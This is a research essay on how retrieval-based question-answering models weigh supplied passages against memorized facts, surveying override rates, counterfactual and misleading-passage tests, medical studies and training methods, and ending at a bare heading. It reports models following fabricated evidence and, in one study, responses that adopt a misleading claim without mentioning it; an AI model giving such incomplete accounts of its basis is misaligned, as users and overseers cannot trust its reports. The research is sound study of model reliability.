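Suppose a pipeline answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the same model answers 60 of those 80 correctly with no evidence. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) would call the 60 "known knowledge". The model needed the evidence for the other 20, but it may have used the evidence for all, some or none of the 60. So anywhere from 20 to 80 of the correct answers could have come from the evidence, and the accuracy score doesn't show how many did.

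Suppose someone alters the evidence for the 60 questions to support different answers, and the model keeps its old answer to 12 of them. The override rate is 12/60, or 20%. The other 48 answers changed, but they may not all match the altered passages. Longpre and colleagues separately count answers that match neither source. If 40 answers match the altered passages and eight match neither source, the memorization ratio excludes those eight and is 12/(12 + 40), or about 23%.

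None of this shows what produced the 48 answers before the edit, when memory and evidence agreed. Suppose one model always takes its answer from the passage, and another answers from memory unless the passage contradicts it. Both would answer "Germany" with the original passage and "Taiwan" with the altered one, so the test doesn't distinguish them. They would differ if the passage didn't name an enemy. Then the first would abstain, and the second would answer "Germany".

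Tests with altered passages are worth running, but they support the evidence-only claim only for the answers that switched to the new passage. A model that follows one edit may not follow a less plausible one. This limits an otherwise fair defense of the claim, which is that the difference between the two answerers doesn't matter as long as the passage contains the answer, because both follow the text whatever facts are in their weights.

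The 12 overrides are ambiguous too. Wallat and colleagues note that a model whose citation was faithful might turn to its memory after someone alters the cited document. It could have read "Germany" in the original passage and recalled it only when the edited one looked wrong. So the 20% measures how often memory prevails over this kind of contrary text, not how often memory produced the original answers.

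Erasing facts from the weights has a similar problem. Tutek and colleagues note that when an answer survives the erasure, the model may have had several valid ways to reach it. If the passage and the weights are each enough to produce "Germany", removing the fact from only one of them leaves the answer unchanged.

### What the text-flow claim is still worth

Even if defenders give up the evidence-only claim, the bottleneck still helps a developer find out why an answer is wrong. Either the selection lacked the necessary sentence or the answerer went wrong despite having it, and Jacovi and Goldberg note that the two faults need different repairs. A user can also dispute an answer by pointing to a relevant sentence that the selector left out. But the designer can guarantee only that the answerer received no other text from the document, because unselected text may still have determined what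 was selected, as the "Iran" example shows.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose a design with a more modest aim. The system first makes its decision from the full text, then selects words that support it, and then checks that the predictor reaches the same decision from those words alone. It presents the selected words as support for the decision, not as its source. For many users that would be enough. A lawyer who wants to know whether a case supports a statement can read the cited passage, wherever the model got the statement.

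In question answering, however, memory could undermine the final check. A model that remembers "Germany" may give that answer whatever evidence is selected, even if none is, so the developer would also have to run the question without the evidence. For an operator who corrects a document and needs the answer to change with it, it is also not enough that the document supports the answer. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should cite itself or give no citation, but a system could do that reliably only if it could tell which source it had used.

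## The case that models should use what they remember

A system may give good answers even if it can't identify which source it used, and many researchers care more about the quality of the answers. They don't regard the use of memory as a flaw. Some doubt that a model could read a passage without using memory, and others worry more about what a model does when the passage is false.

### What reading takes for granted

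Suppose the passage is "Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille", and the question is which country he was in. Almost anyone would answer France, but the passage doesn't mention France, so the answer depends on knowing where the two cities are.

Researchers met this problem when they began testing whether software could judge what follows from a text. In *Local Textual Inference*, Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005) tried to separate knowledge of language from knowledge of the world. If Tony Hall arrived in Baghdad on Sunday night, he was in Baghdad that night because of what "arrived" means. Knowing that Baghdad is in Iraq requires knowledge of the world. But they weren't sure whether knowing that Tuesday follows Monday is knowledge of language or of the world, and they thought it pointless to exclude facts as stable and familiar as Baghdad's location. They called the separation artificial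 but kept it because it divides a hard problem into manageable pieces.

*Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) later defined implication relative to a group of people. One text implies another for a group if a typical member, on reading the first, would be justified in inferring the second. "There are Algerians in Paris" implies that there are Algerians in France, since people generally know where Paris is. "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" implies that he is from New Zealand for New Zealanders, but not for readers who have never heard of the city.

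Tests of whether a source supports an answer have the same difficulty. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) ask whether a typical reader would accept the statement with "According to the source" in front of it. If the source gives the running times of three films, a reader can add them up to 558 minutes. To accept that as the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, the reader also has to know that these are its three films, and Rashkin and colleagues note that such knowledge may vary from person to person. *ExpertQA* (2023) compared automatic checks with experts' judgments and found that the automatic checks required evidence for every part of a claim, while the experts relied more on what they already knew.

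So the claim that an answer rests *only* on the evidence is incomplete unless it specifies how much background knowledge counts as part of reading. The strict version requires that an answerer with different facts in its weights would give the same answer. This fails even for Ali's train, because an answerer whose weights put Paris and Marseille in Italy would answer "Italy". Creswell and Shanahan reduced the problem by supplying facts as basic as a runway being a pathway for airplanes, but nobody could write out all the background knowledge needed to understand an ordinary contract.

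This is a good argument against the strict claim, but it doesn't justify every use of memory. If Ali's train ran from Rome to Naples, the answer would change to Italy, so the answer still depends on the text, and memory supplies the country the cities are in. But a model may be able to answer "Germany" to the question about World War I without any text. Korman and colleagues' definition doesn't clearly separate the two cases, because a historian who read that the United States declared war in April 1917 would be justified in inferring that the enemy was Germany. Checking whether the answer changes with the text separates them better.

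### When the evidence is wrong

A model that follows its evidence faithfully will repeat the errors in it. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) measured how often this makes a model give up a correct answer, using 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 74 of them correctly from memory, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered 49. Yigit-Sert then repeated the questions each model had answered correctly, this time with three passages, either real ones from Wikipedia or false ones that a model had written in an encyclopedic tone. The prompt asked for the most reliable information if the passages conflicted. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that became incorrect.

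| Passages supplied | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three from Wikipedia | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Two from Wikipedia, one false | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| One from Wikipedia, two false | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three false | 56.8% | 56.3% |

In one case, a model answered that the human brain has 86 billion neurons, then changed its answer to 97 billion after reading false passages.

The first row is the surprising one, because both models lost more than a third of their correct answers when nobody had tampered with the passages. Three false passages added only 19 points to GPT-4o's losses. Yigit-Sert suggests that the Wikipedia passages, which software had chosen, were sometimes noisy or incomplete. Her confidence ratings fit this explanation. She rated the wording of each wrong answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (definite), and GPT-4o's average was 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with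 three real ones. Since the highest possible rating is 2, its wrong answers to the real passages averaged no more than 0.4, so most of them must have been hedged. In some cases, the passages probably didn't settle the question and the model wouldn't commit to an answer. An evidence-only system should do that, but a user who wanted the answer would have been better off without the passages.

Medicine provides more alarming examples. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, started from 203 questions about whether a treatment raises, lowers or doesn't change some outcome, each with reports of real clinical trials. They replaced the treatment's name throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. Without the reports, the nine models tested were more likely to answer "uncertain"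 about these treatments. With the reports, they mostly gave the answer that the original trial supported, treating the substitute as if it were the real treatment. Even when the prompt urged skepticism, every model's rate of "uncertain" answers was, on average, less than 13 percentage points higher for the substitutes than for the real treatments. One model reasoned that a "SIM card" might be a flat, possibly absorbable material.

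The questions began with words such as "Given these studies", so a model that reported the result was answering what it had been asked, though it left out the warning a doctor would add. Mo and colleagues accept that following the context is usually desirable, but they object that the models seem to have no point at which they stop following it.

More recent models resist misleading context better, but not for very good reasons. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. When the sentence was a fabricated clinical claim, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the false answer it supported 21% of the time, compared with 63% for a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. But when the sentence merely asserted that the false answer was correct, without supporting evidence,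 GPT-5.4 chose that answer 49% of the time. An assertion attributed to an authority raised the rate by 71 points, while one attributed to a patient raised it by only 4. GPT-5.4 evidently had enough medical knowledge to reject many of the misleading sentences, but it accepted bare assertions more often than fabricated clinical claims.

### Training a model to fall back on memory

If models give up correct answers too easily, developers can train them to keep those answers. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes one such method, Knowledgeable-R1. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

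For each question, the model writes one group of answers from the question alone and another from the question with passages. An answer scores according to whether it is correct, whichever source it came from. The method then treats the remembered answers as if the model had written them with the passages present, and compares both groups:

Â = (R − mean(U)) / (std(U) + ε)

R is the score of a remembered answer, U is the set of scores from both groups, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the passages are misleading, so four answers based on them score 0 while four remembered answers score 1. The mean and standard deviation of the eight scores are both 0.5, so each remembered answer gets an advantage of about +1. Training then makes the model more likely to write that answer even when its input contains the misleading passages.

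But passages usually help, so remembered answers would lose most of these comparisons and the model would learn to stop answering from memory. To prevent this, the method multiplies the negative advantages of remembered answers by a factor between 0.01 and 1, which it adjusts during training.

The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, on questions that take several steps of reasoning. Half of the training passages for this test were correct and half were wrong. The last column covers only questions the model could already answer from memory.

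| Method | Correct passages | Wrong passages | Wrong passages, answer in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, no extra training | 65.68% | 13.47% | 32.47% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with passages | 77.56% | 26.94% | 57.61% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 75.08% | 43.94% | 89.61% |

The last column shows a large gain, with a small loss when the passages are correct. The model may partly have learned to recognize the style of this benchmark's false passages, since it trained on so many of them. But the method still beat ordinary reinforcement learning on wrong passages when only 1% of the training passages were wrong.

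A harder problem is that a correct update and a false claim can look the same to the model, because both contradict its memory. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* recognizes this risk, using a country's new capital city as its example, and tries to offset it by adding a term for passage-based answers to the training objective. Where the model's memory was wrong and the passages were right, its method, Knowledgeable-R1, scored 69.06% on one set of questions, against 72.20% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and 73.05% against 72.04% on another. Any loss is therefore modest. But a model's wrong answers from memory include many weak guesses, which a passage can easily displace. An operator who updates a document has to displace a firmer memory, of a fact that was true for years and appeared many times in training.

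### Answers that show both sources

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, argue that a model should let the user settle such conflicts. It should recognize that the text and its memory disagree, identify where, and give an answer from each. For the Taiwan passage, the model would report that the text names Taiwan but its own memory gives Germany.

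The researchers tested GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. They had it write a short text about each of 9,083 subjects, then changed a name, a date or the subject itself to produce a conflicting passage. When asked whether a passage conflicted with its memory, the model hardly ever reported a conflict that wasn't there, but it detected only 14.4% of the real ones. Checking the passage sentence by sentence raised this to 72.8%. When asked for one answer from the passage and one from memory, the model got both right 3.1% of the time, usually because it gave only one answer. A prompt that separated the two tasks more firmly raised the rate to 56.9%. These figures are too old to show what current models can do, but GPT-3.5's results depended heavily on the instructions.

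*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the conflict with separate software instead of asking the model about it. The system computes three numbers: how closely the passage matches the topic of the question, how factually consistent the two are, and how confident the model is that it can answer from memory. The first two come from a pair of encoders, programs that turn sentences into vectors. Both were trained on statements paired with paraphrases, contradictions and unrelated sentences. The topic encoder learned to place a contradiction close to the original statement, while the factual encoder learned to place it far away. The system converts the three numbers into a vector and adds it to the start of the model's input. Compared with prompting alone, this reduced how often the model followed misleading passages by 29.3 points.

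A developer can inspect the three numbers, which makes the system more transparent than a model that settles the conflict silently. But the numbers only describe the situation before the model answers, so they don't show which source the answer came from.

The model's own account of its answer isn't reliable either. In a subset of their questions, Linzmayer and Elhadad checked whether GPT-5.4's visible response mentioned the misleading sentence. When the sentence was a bare assertion, 87% of responses didn't mention it, and 61% of those had adopted the false answer. A second model that read only the visible responses detected at most 32% of the misled answers from any of the three models tested, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

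A developer could avoid relying on the model's account of where an answer came from by running it twice, once without the evidence and once with it, and showing both answers. The first answer would come from memory, but the second might too, so the developer would still need to test the label "from your documents", as in any other pipeline.

### Accuracy and traceability

Defenders of evidence-only answers can accept most of this case. They can reply that a system may use what it remembers, as long as it doesn't present the evidence it was given as the full basis of its answer. This reply separates the goal of accuracy from that of traceability, which means that a user can follow an answer back to the material it came from.

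Rashkin and colleagues make a similar distinction by testing whether a source supports a statement, regardless of whether the statement is true. With the edited passage, the false answer "Taiwan" passes their test and the true answer "Germany" fails. Support is only part of traceability, since a model can recall an answer first and then find a passage that supports it. But even requiring only support conflicts with accuracy when the document is wrong.

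Which goal should take priority depends on the question. A patient who asks whether a drug works wants the truth, and a faithful summary of a fabricated trial could do harm. A lawyer who asks how much notice a contract requires wants the number in the contract, however unusual, and a model that replaced it with the customary thirty days would be wrong. The Knowledgeable-R1 reward fits the patient's question better than the lawyer's. It gives "Germany" full credit when the passage names Taiwan, and it does not encourage the model to disclose that it set the passage aside.

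Memory could also be used to check the evidence without supplying the answer. Mo and colleagues tested a version of this in which one model flagged implausible or dangerous evidence and passed the warning to another model along with the trial reports. The second model became slightly more uncertain but still tended to follow the reports. A stricter pipeline could withhold the answer whenever the first model raised a flag. That would block the answer about mustard gas, but it might also block answers based on a newly updated document, because the checking model's memory can be out of date.

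## How often models override evidence that contradicts them

Published estimates of how often models override contradicting evidence range from 0.1% to 75%, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from them. The highest rates were measured in small models from 2021, tested on passages in which software had replaced one name with another. Recent models nearly always follow a passage that contradicts what they remember if it is the only evidence they have. They are more likely to keep the remembered answer if it also appears in the text, if they have already given it in the same conversation, or if the prompt encourages them to answer from memory.

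### The first measurements

Longpre and colleagues tested T5, a Google language model that they had trained further to answer questions from a retrieved passage. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia, or from NewsQA, which asks about news stories. They gave the model the right passage directly, without a search step, first in its original form and then with the answer replaced by a different one. They counted only the questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage.

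From these they computed the memorization ratio M, where p_o is the share of cases in which the model kept the original answer and p_s the share in which it gave the substitute:

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

The model trained on Natural Questions kept the original answer up to 20% of the time, and the one trained on NewsQA up to 75%. Even the Natural Questions model rarely gave the substitute answer from the edited passage more than half the time, because many of its answers matched neither the original nor the substitute. For example, when an edited passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" (Spanish for "the crazy chicken"), the model answered "the oiled bird".

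Larger models overrode the evidence more often. On questions close to the training material, the ratio rose from under 15% for the 60-million-parameter version to at least 50% for the 11-billion-parameter version, with no sign of leveling off. Anyone extrapolating from that trend in 2021 would have expected today's models to ignore most of the evidence they were given.

That hasn't happened, partly because the experiment measured an unusual kind of memory. The ratio was 27.1% on test questions whose answers had also appeared in the question-answering training, and 1.5% on the rest. So the model was mostly repeating answers from its recent training on this task. A company that gives a general-purpose model its own documents usually hasn't trained the model on the questions its staff will ask.

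The swaps also damaged the passages. Longpre and colleagues graded a sample by hand and judged 84% of the edited passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals. They found the intended answer in 82% of the edited passages and 91% of the originals. In a separate test, they made deliberately nonsensical swaps. The model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time when a name replaced a date or number, though they concede that a model may have good reason to doubt such a passage.

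### Training on unreliable passages

Longpre and colleagues found another cause in the passages used to train the model. They trained versions of it on lower-ranked search results, and the less often those passages contained the answer, the higher the memorization ratio was. When every training passage contained the answer, the model hardly ever answered from memory. This makes sense, because when a passage lacks the answer, the model can get the training question right only by memorizing the answer.

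Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the swap with systems that use several passages, replacing the answer in every passage that mentioned it. The main system they tested, Fusion-in-Decoder, reads up to 100 passages together for each question. The table gives their results on Natural Questions. The second column is the share of questions for which a search for that many passages finds the right answer.

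| Passages per question in training | Searches that find the answer | Passages in the test | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5% | 1 | 14.1% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 1 | 4.2% |
| 20 | 83.1% | 1 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 88.7% | 1 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 88.7% | 100 | 3.6% |

In the fourth row, a model trained on 100 passages and then tested on a single altered passage almost never kept its old answer, so training matters more than the amount of evidence the model is given when tested. The rows aren't perfectly comparable, since each version was tested only on questions it had first answered correctly, but the fall from 14.1% is too large for that to explain. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the ratio fell from 34.8% with one passage to 8.5% with 100.

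A model can have a low ratio without reading carefully. Chen, Zhang and Choi also edited passages so that they no longer supported any answer. For a question about when the Buffalo Bills last won their division, they negated a statement that the 1995 team won it. The systems still tended to return answers that the passages no longer supported, and with high confidence. They were copying a likely-looking phrase from the passage instead of answering from memory, but most people wouldn't call that answering from the evidence.

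### Clues left in the passage

By 2023 the models were much larger, but the results still conflicted. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, traced the conflict to the use of word swaps to create contradictory passages. In one example, "London" replaces "Washington D.C.", producing a sentence in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. The rest of the sentence still points to the original answer, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." despite instructions to answer from the passage. Larger models were less likely to follow such passages than smaller ones from the same series, perhaps because they are better at detecting inconsistencies.

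Xie and colleagues first asked each model a question without giving it any text, and had it explain its answer. They then picked a different answer and had ChatGPT write a passage from scratch with made-up support for it. In one passage, ChatGPT wrote that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, and mentioned a royal palace there and a listing on the French government's website. Another program checked that each passage supported its answer. The researchers also dropped any question on which a model changed its answer when given its own explanation, since it evidently had no firm memory to begin with.

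The models then had to choose between the remembered answer, the contrary one and "uncertain". When they were given two contrary passages and none supporting the remembered answer, the memorization ratio on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works, fell to 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. The highest ratio among the eight models was 15.8%, for Google's PaLM 2. Xie and colleagues read 50 of the cases in which a model kept its remembered answer, and most involved either common sense that is hard to displace or a passage that didn't directly contradict the model's answer.

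They concluded that models accept evidence when it is coherent and convincing. Coherence seems to matter more. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five recent models a single statement with no supporting detail, such as that a certain person directed a certain film. Four of the five followed it at least 96% of the time. A bare statement isn't persuasive, but it also has no details that clash with its claim.

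Elaborating a false statement does make models follow it more often when they are less compliant to begin with. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, studied 31 models with public weights and up to 32 billion parameters. Their basic test gives a model a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asks what the capital of Poland is. When they replaced the statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) that developed the same falsehood, all 31 models followed the text more often, by a median of 19 percentage points.

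But some of this may have little to do with persuasion. In the Pythia family of models, placing a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question could have as much effect as the coherent passage. It raised the rate at which the 2.8-billion-parameter version followed the text from 29% to 93%. In other families, the same paragraph often lowered the rate, by as much as 38.8 percentage points. Giving the false statement twice was more reliable, at least for Pythia, and brought every size of the model to between 85% and 97%. Sun and colleagues also found that repeating a contrary passage made models rely on it about as much as adding a careful explanation of why it was right, and sometimes more.

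### When the remembered answer is in the text too

All these tests removed the model's remembered answer from the evidence. A search over a real collection may well return an outdated page alongside a corrected one, and the outdated page can contain the remembered answer.

Xie and colleagues tested this by mixing contrary passages with passages that supported the model's memory. The table shows the memorization ratio on PopQA.

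| Passages that support the remembered answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| 1 of 3 | 30.0% | 50.3% | 34.6% |
| 1 of 2 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 of 4 | 63.3% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 86.2% | 91.0% | 83.7% |

Xie and colleagues call this a strong confirmation bias. The term fits GPT-4, which gave the remembered answer half of the time even when two of the three passages contradicted it. The evidence for ChatGPT is weaker. It leaned toward memory with two passages on each side, but with one on each side it scored 43.0%, and a model with no preference would score 50%. The passage supporting the remembered answer was also often the model's own earlier explanation, so some of the preference could be for text that resembles the model's own writing.

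The order of the passages also mattered. Llama 2 7B gave the remembered answer 33.3% of the time when the passage supporting that answer came first and 82.8% when the contrary passage came first, so it evidently favored the later passage. The order hardly affected GPT-4's answers.

Chen, Zhang and Choi found the same tendency in older systems. When they changed the answer in only some of the passages on a question, the systems tended to give the version that matched their memory. The conflict lowered the systems' confidence only slightly, so a developer couldn't have used a drop in confidence to detect these cases.

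Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, objected to made-up evidence of any kind. They argued that in practice people give a model documents because the documents are right and the model may be wrong. They therefore collected questions that a model answered incorrectly from memory and gave it a real passage containing the right answer. For example, if a model answers from memory that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, it is given a biographical passage stating that the disease was cholera.

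Across six sets of questions, two small models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, kept their wrong answer despite a contradicting document in only 0.1% to 3.4% of cases. The much larger Mixtral 8x7B did so in 0.1% to 6.2%. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models ignoring contrary documents is not a significant problem in practice. The models made many other mistakes, and misreading the document was much more common than overriding it. On average, Llama 2 7B answered correctly 77.0% of the time, kept its old answer 1.6% of the time, and switched to a different wrong answer in the remaining fifth or so of cases.

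When models did override the document, their wrong answer often appeared in it. For example, one question was about the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. According to the passage, Coldplay headlined, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. The model had answered "Beyoncé" from memory, and it gave the same answer after being shown the passage. When Llama 2 7B kept its answer from memory, that answer appeared in the passage 32% to 88% of the time, depending on the set of questions, compared with 5% to 28% across all conflicts between its memory and the passage.

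Harder questions could explain that pattern, so Kortukov and colleagues tested the effect directly by adding the model's wrong answer after the passage. Although they labeled the addition "Unrelated text", it raised the rate at which Llama 2 7B kept its answer on Natural Questions from 1.4% to 12.5%. Blanking out the wrong answer where it already appeared in the passage lowered the rate by at most 1.8 percentage points, and many of the affected answers changed to other wrong ones.

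Operators have good reason to remove outdated pages from the collection. A model will usually follow a corrected page if it is the only one retrieved, but if the outdated page is retrieved too, the model's memory may determine which one it follows.

### After the model has given its own answer

Jeripity Venkata argues that researchers have disagreed for so long because they were comparing different situations. A document may come alone, it may contradict an answer the model has already given, or the prompt may specify which source to use. Jeripity Venkata tested this with 9,970 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Most of the calls used 450 PopQA questions, many of which asked who directed or wrote something.

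Each model first answered a question with no supporting text. A program then randomly chose a wrong answer of the right type and put it in a one-sentence statement. For example, Gus Trikonis directed the obscure film *Supercock*, but the statement named David Nutter as the director. In the simplest condition, the model received only this statement and the question. In another, the conversation already contained the question and the model's own answer. The user then said that a new source disagreed, gave the statement and asked again.

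The table shows how often each model followed the false statement. The last two columns split the second condition's results by how many views the subject's Wikipedia page gets, which roughly indicates how often the fact appeared in training.

| Model | Statement alone | After its own answer | Least-viewed subjects | Most-viewed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
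| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

The first column is the best available evidence that current models defer to text, because nobody told the models to trust the statement and the statement included no reason to trust it.

The second column is harder to interpret. Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop to the model having already committed to an answer, and points out that telling Claude or GPT-5.5 in a single message what it had said before made much less difference (94.2% and 98.2%). But only the longer conversation included the remark that a new source disagreed, which might make a model more cautious even if it had never answered. Also, not every departure from the statement is an override. DeepSeek hedged or gave a third answer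 in 25.5% of these conversations, so it kept its original answer in only about 21%.

Whatever the cause, a pipeline's design can affect how often this happens. An assistant that answers from memory, then searches, then answers again in the same conversation is in the situation shown in the second column. A pipeline that makes a fresh call with only the question and the selection, as Diehl and Lim's does, is closer to the first.

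The theory fits some of the older findings better than others. Jeripity Venkata attributes the low ratios that Chen, Zhang and Choi found to the large number of agreeing passages. But their system's ratio was just as low when it read a single passage, as long as it had been trained on many. Jeripity Venkata also accepts Xie and colleagues' view that the quality of a single passage determines whether a model follows it, but didn't vary that quality in these tests.

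Li, Li and colleagues note in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* that most earlier research set the model's memory against either a document's claims or a user's, although a deployed assistant often has to deal with both at once.

### Well-known facts and larger models

In the two-turn test, the models abandoned obscure facts more often than famous ones, and the gap was more than 20 points for four of the five models. Xie and colleagues had found the same pattern with mixed evidence, where GPT-4's memorization ratio reached 80% on the most popular subjects. But when the false statement was given alone, popularity made almost no difference for any model except Llama. Claude, for example, followed the false statement on 98.7% of the most-viewed subjects.

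For most of the five models, compliance did not drop sharply on famous subjects, as it should have if guessing accounted for the results in the first column of the table. Guessing was a concern because the models had answered only 39.6% to 62.0% of the questions correctly without text, so in many cases they had no real knowledge to override.

Llama followed a lone statement on only 72.0% of the most-viewed subjects. A few of its refusals were reasonable, such as when a randomly drawn answer made Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king who lived around 1800 BCE, the father of the American senator Rand Paul. But most of its refusals were on questions it had answered correctly from memory. When a single message restated its earlier answer, Llama followed the false statement on 83.0% of the questions it had gotten wrong and 56.6% of those it had gotten right.

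That gap limits what we can conclude from Kortukov and colleagues' low rates, since they tested only wrong memories, which are often weak guesses. The newer tests don't show how firmly a model holds on to a fact that was true until recently, because they use facts that don't change, such as a film's director. Jeripity Venkata checked whether models behaved differently on subjects whose entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, are edited often, and found no effect. But the count included edits to any part of the entry, not just to the fact being tested.

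Fouilhé and colleagues measured frequency differently, by how often a country's name appears in ordinary text. In 17 of the 31 models they tested, contradicting evidence was clearly less likely to override the memorized capital when the country was frequently mentioned. This relationship disappeared in two of the larger models, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. One explanation they offer is that these models trained on so much text that even rare facts are firmly stored.

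They also confirmed that larger models rely on memory more. Over all six kinds of fact they tested, the rank correlation between a model's size and how often it answered from memory was 0.53, where 1 would mean that every larger model relied on memory more than every smaller one. This is partly because larger models have memorized more facts. The smaller Pythia models could not name the author of a single book in the test, so they had no memorized answers to override the text with. The correlation was 0.81 for authors, but only 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages, which most of the models could recall well.

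Size also doesn't reliably predict how much a particular model relies on memory, because later training can raise or lower that reliance. After initial training on raw text, developers train a model further to follow instructions or to reason. On average, this further training lowered Qwen3's use of memory by 12.7 points, but raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-following version of Ministral 3, a model family from the French company Mistral. This may be why the trend that Longpre and colleagues found didn't continue. The commercial models in Jeripity Venkata's tests are much newer than T5, yet they nearly always accepted a single sentence of contradicting evidence.

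### What the prompt asks for

The wording of the request has the largest effect. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement about the capital fixed and changed only the text after it. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 never gave the remembered capital when a plain question followed, but gave it 95.0% of the time when it had to complete the sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is". For the 32-billion-parameter version, the rate rose from 2.1% to 95.2%. Swings of more than 65 percentage points occurred in every model family they tested except the old GPT-2 models.

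The size of this swing may not carry over to a commercial assistant. Developers would not normally end a prompt with "Of course", and Fouilhé and colleagues gave the models raw text to continue, without the formatting that a chat model normally gets. But the swing does show that an override rate is not a fixed property of a model. Depending on its wording, a benchmark that uses only one prompt could find that the same Qwen3 model almost always follows the text it is given or almost always ignores it.

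Explicit instructions are closer to what pipelines use. Jeripity Venkata gave the five models the same 100 questions and false statements under two sets of instructions. When told to answer only from the document, without using prior knowledge, every model followed the false statement essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, they followed it much less often: GPT-5.5 in 6.1% of cases, Claude in 7.6%, Gemini in 11.8%, Llama in 50.6% and DeepSeek in 70.8%. Gemini had barely resisted in any other condition, but it clearly could when asked, so its results in the earlier table don't reflect an inability to resist.

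On this evidence, the instruction to answer only from the document works almost perfectly, but the results in Sun and colleagues' *Task Matters* are less reassuring. Sun and colleagues used questions on which published sources disagree and identified which answer each model believed. They used a real passage supporting the opposing answer as a plausible contradiction, and had another model rewrite passages to create implausible ones. One question was what caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. For a model that believes a boulder made them, a passage attributing them to the pull of Mars's gravity is a plausible contradiction, and one attributing them to a dance party is an implausible one.

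They then varied the task. Contradictions did little harm when models only had to copy out the sentence with the answer. But when models had to answer from the passage alone and ignore their own beliefs, all of them did worse with a passage that contradicted those beliefs than with one that matched them. GPT-5.2, the strongest model they tested, dropped the most, by about 31 points with implausible passages.

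The two studies gave similar instructions, so the difference in results probably comes from the tasks. In Jeripity Venkata's study, models had to find a name in one short sentence, which is close to copying. In the study by Sun and colleagues, they had to understand a passage, write an explanation and choose among four options, which gives memory more chances to affect the answer. The 31-point loss of accuracy also isn't an override rate, because it includes wrong choices of every kind. Still, a model answering questions in a real pipeline often has to do more than copy a name. If its memory is outdated, it may also treat a correct report of a surprising event as no more likely than a dance party on Phobos.

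A passage can also change the answers a model is told to give from memory. When Sun and colleagues asked for answers from memory but still showed a passage, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% if the passage agreed with its memory, 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% if the contradiction was implausible. Firmer instructions changed the overall scores but not this pattern. The contrast with GPT-5.5's 6.1% is large, but Sun and colleagues' questions have more than one defensible answer, so the model's own view may have been easy to change. Jeripity Venkata's prompt had also warned that the document might be wrong.

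Memory can also affect grading. Many researchers use a language model to decide whether an answer matches the expected one, and some pipelines use one to check answers before the user sees them. Such a checker can reject an answer for being faithful to the document. Sun and colleagues give the example of a passage that recommends treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. Asked whether a person can treat a toothache without a dentist, a model repeated the passage's claims, including that most toothaches need no dentist. The passage supported that answer, but GPT-4o marked it as incorrect because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the humans' agreement with one another was 0.90.

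### When following the text is the mistake

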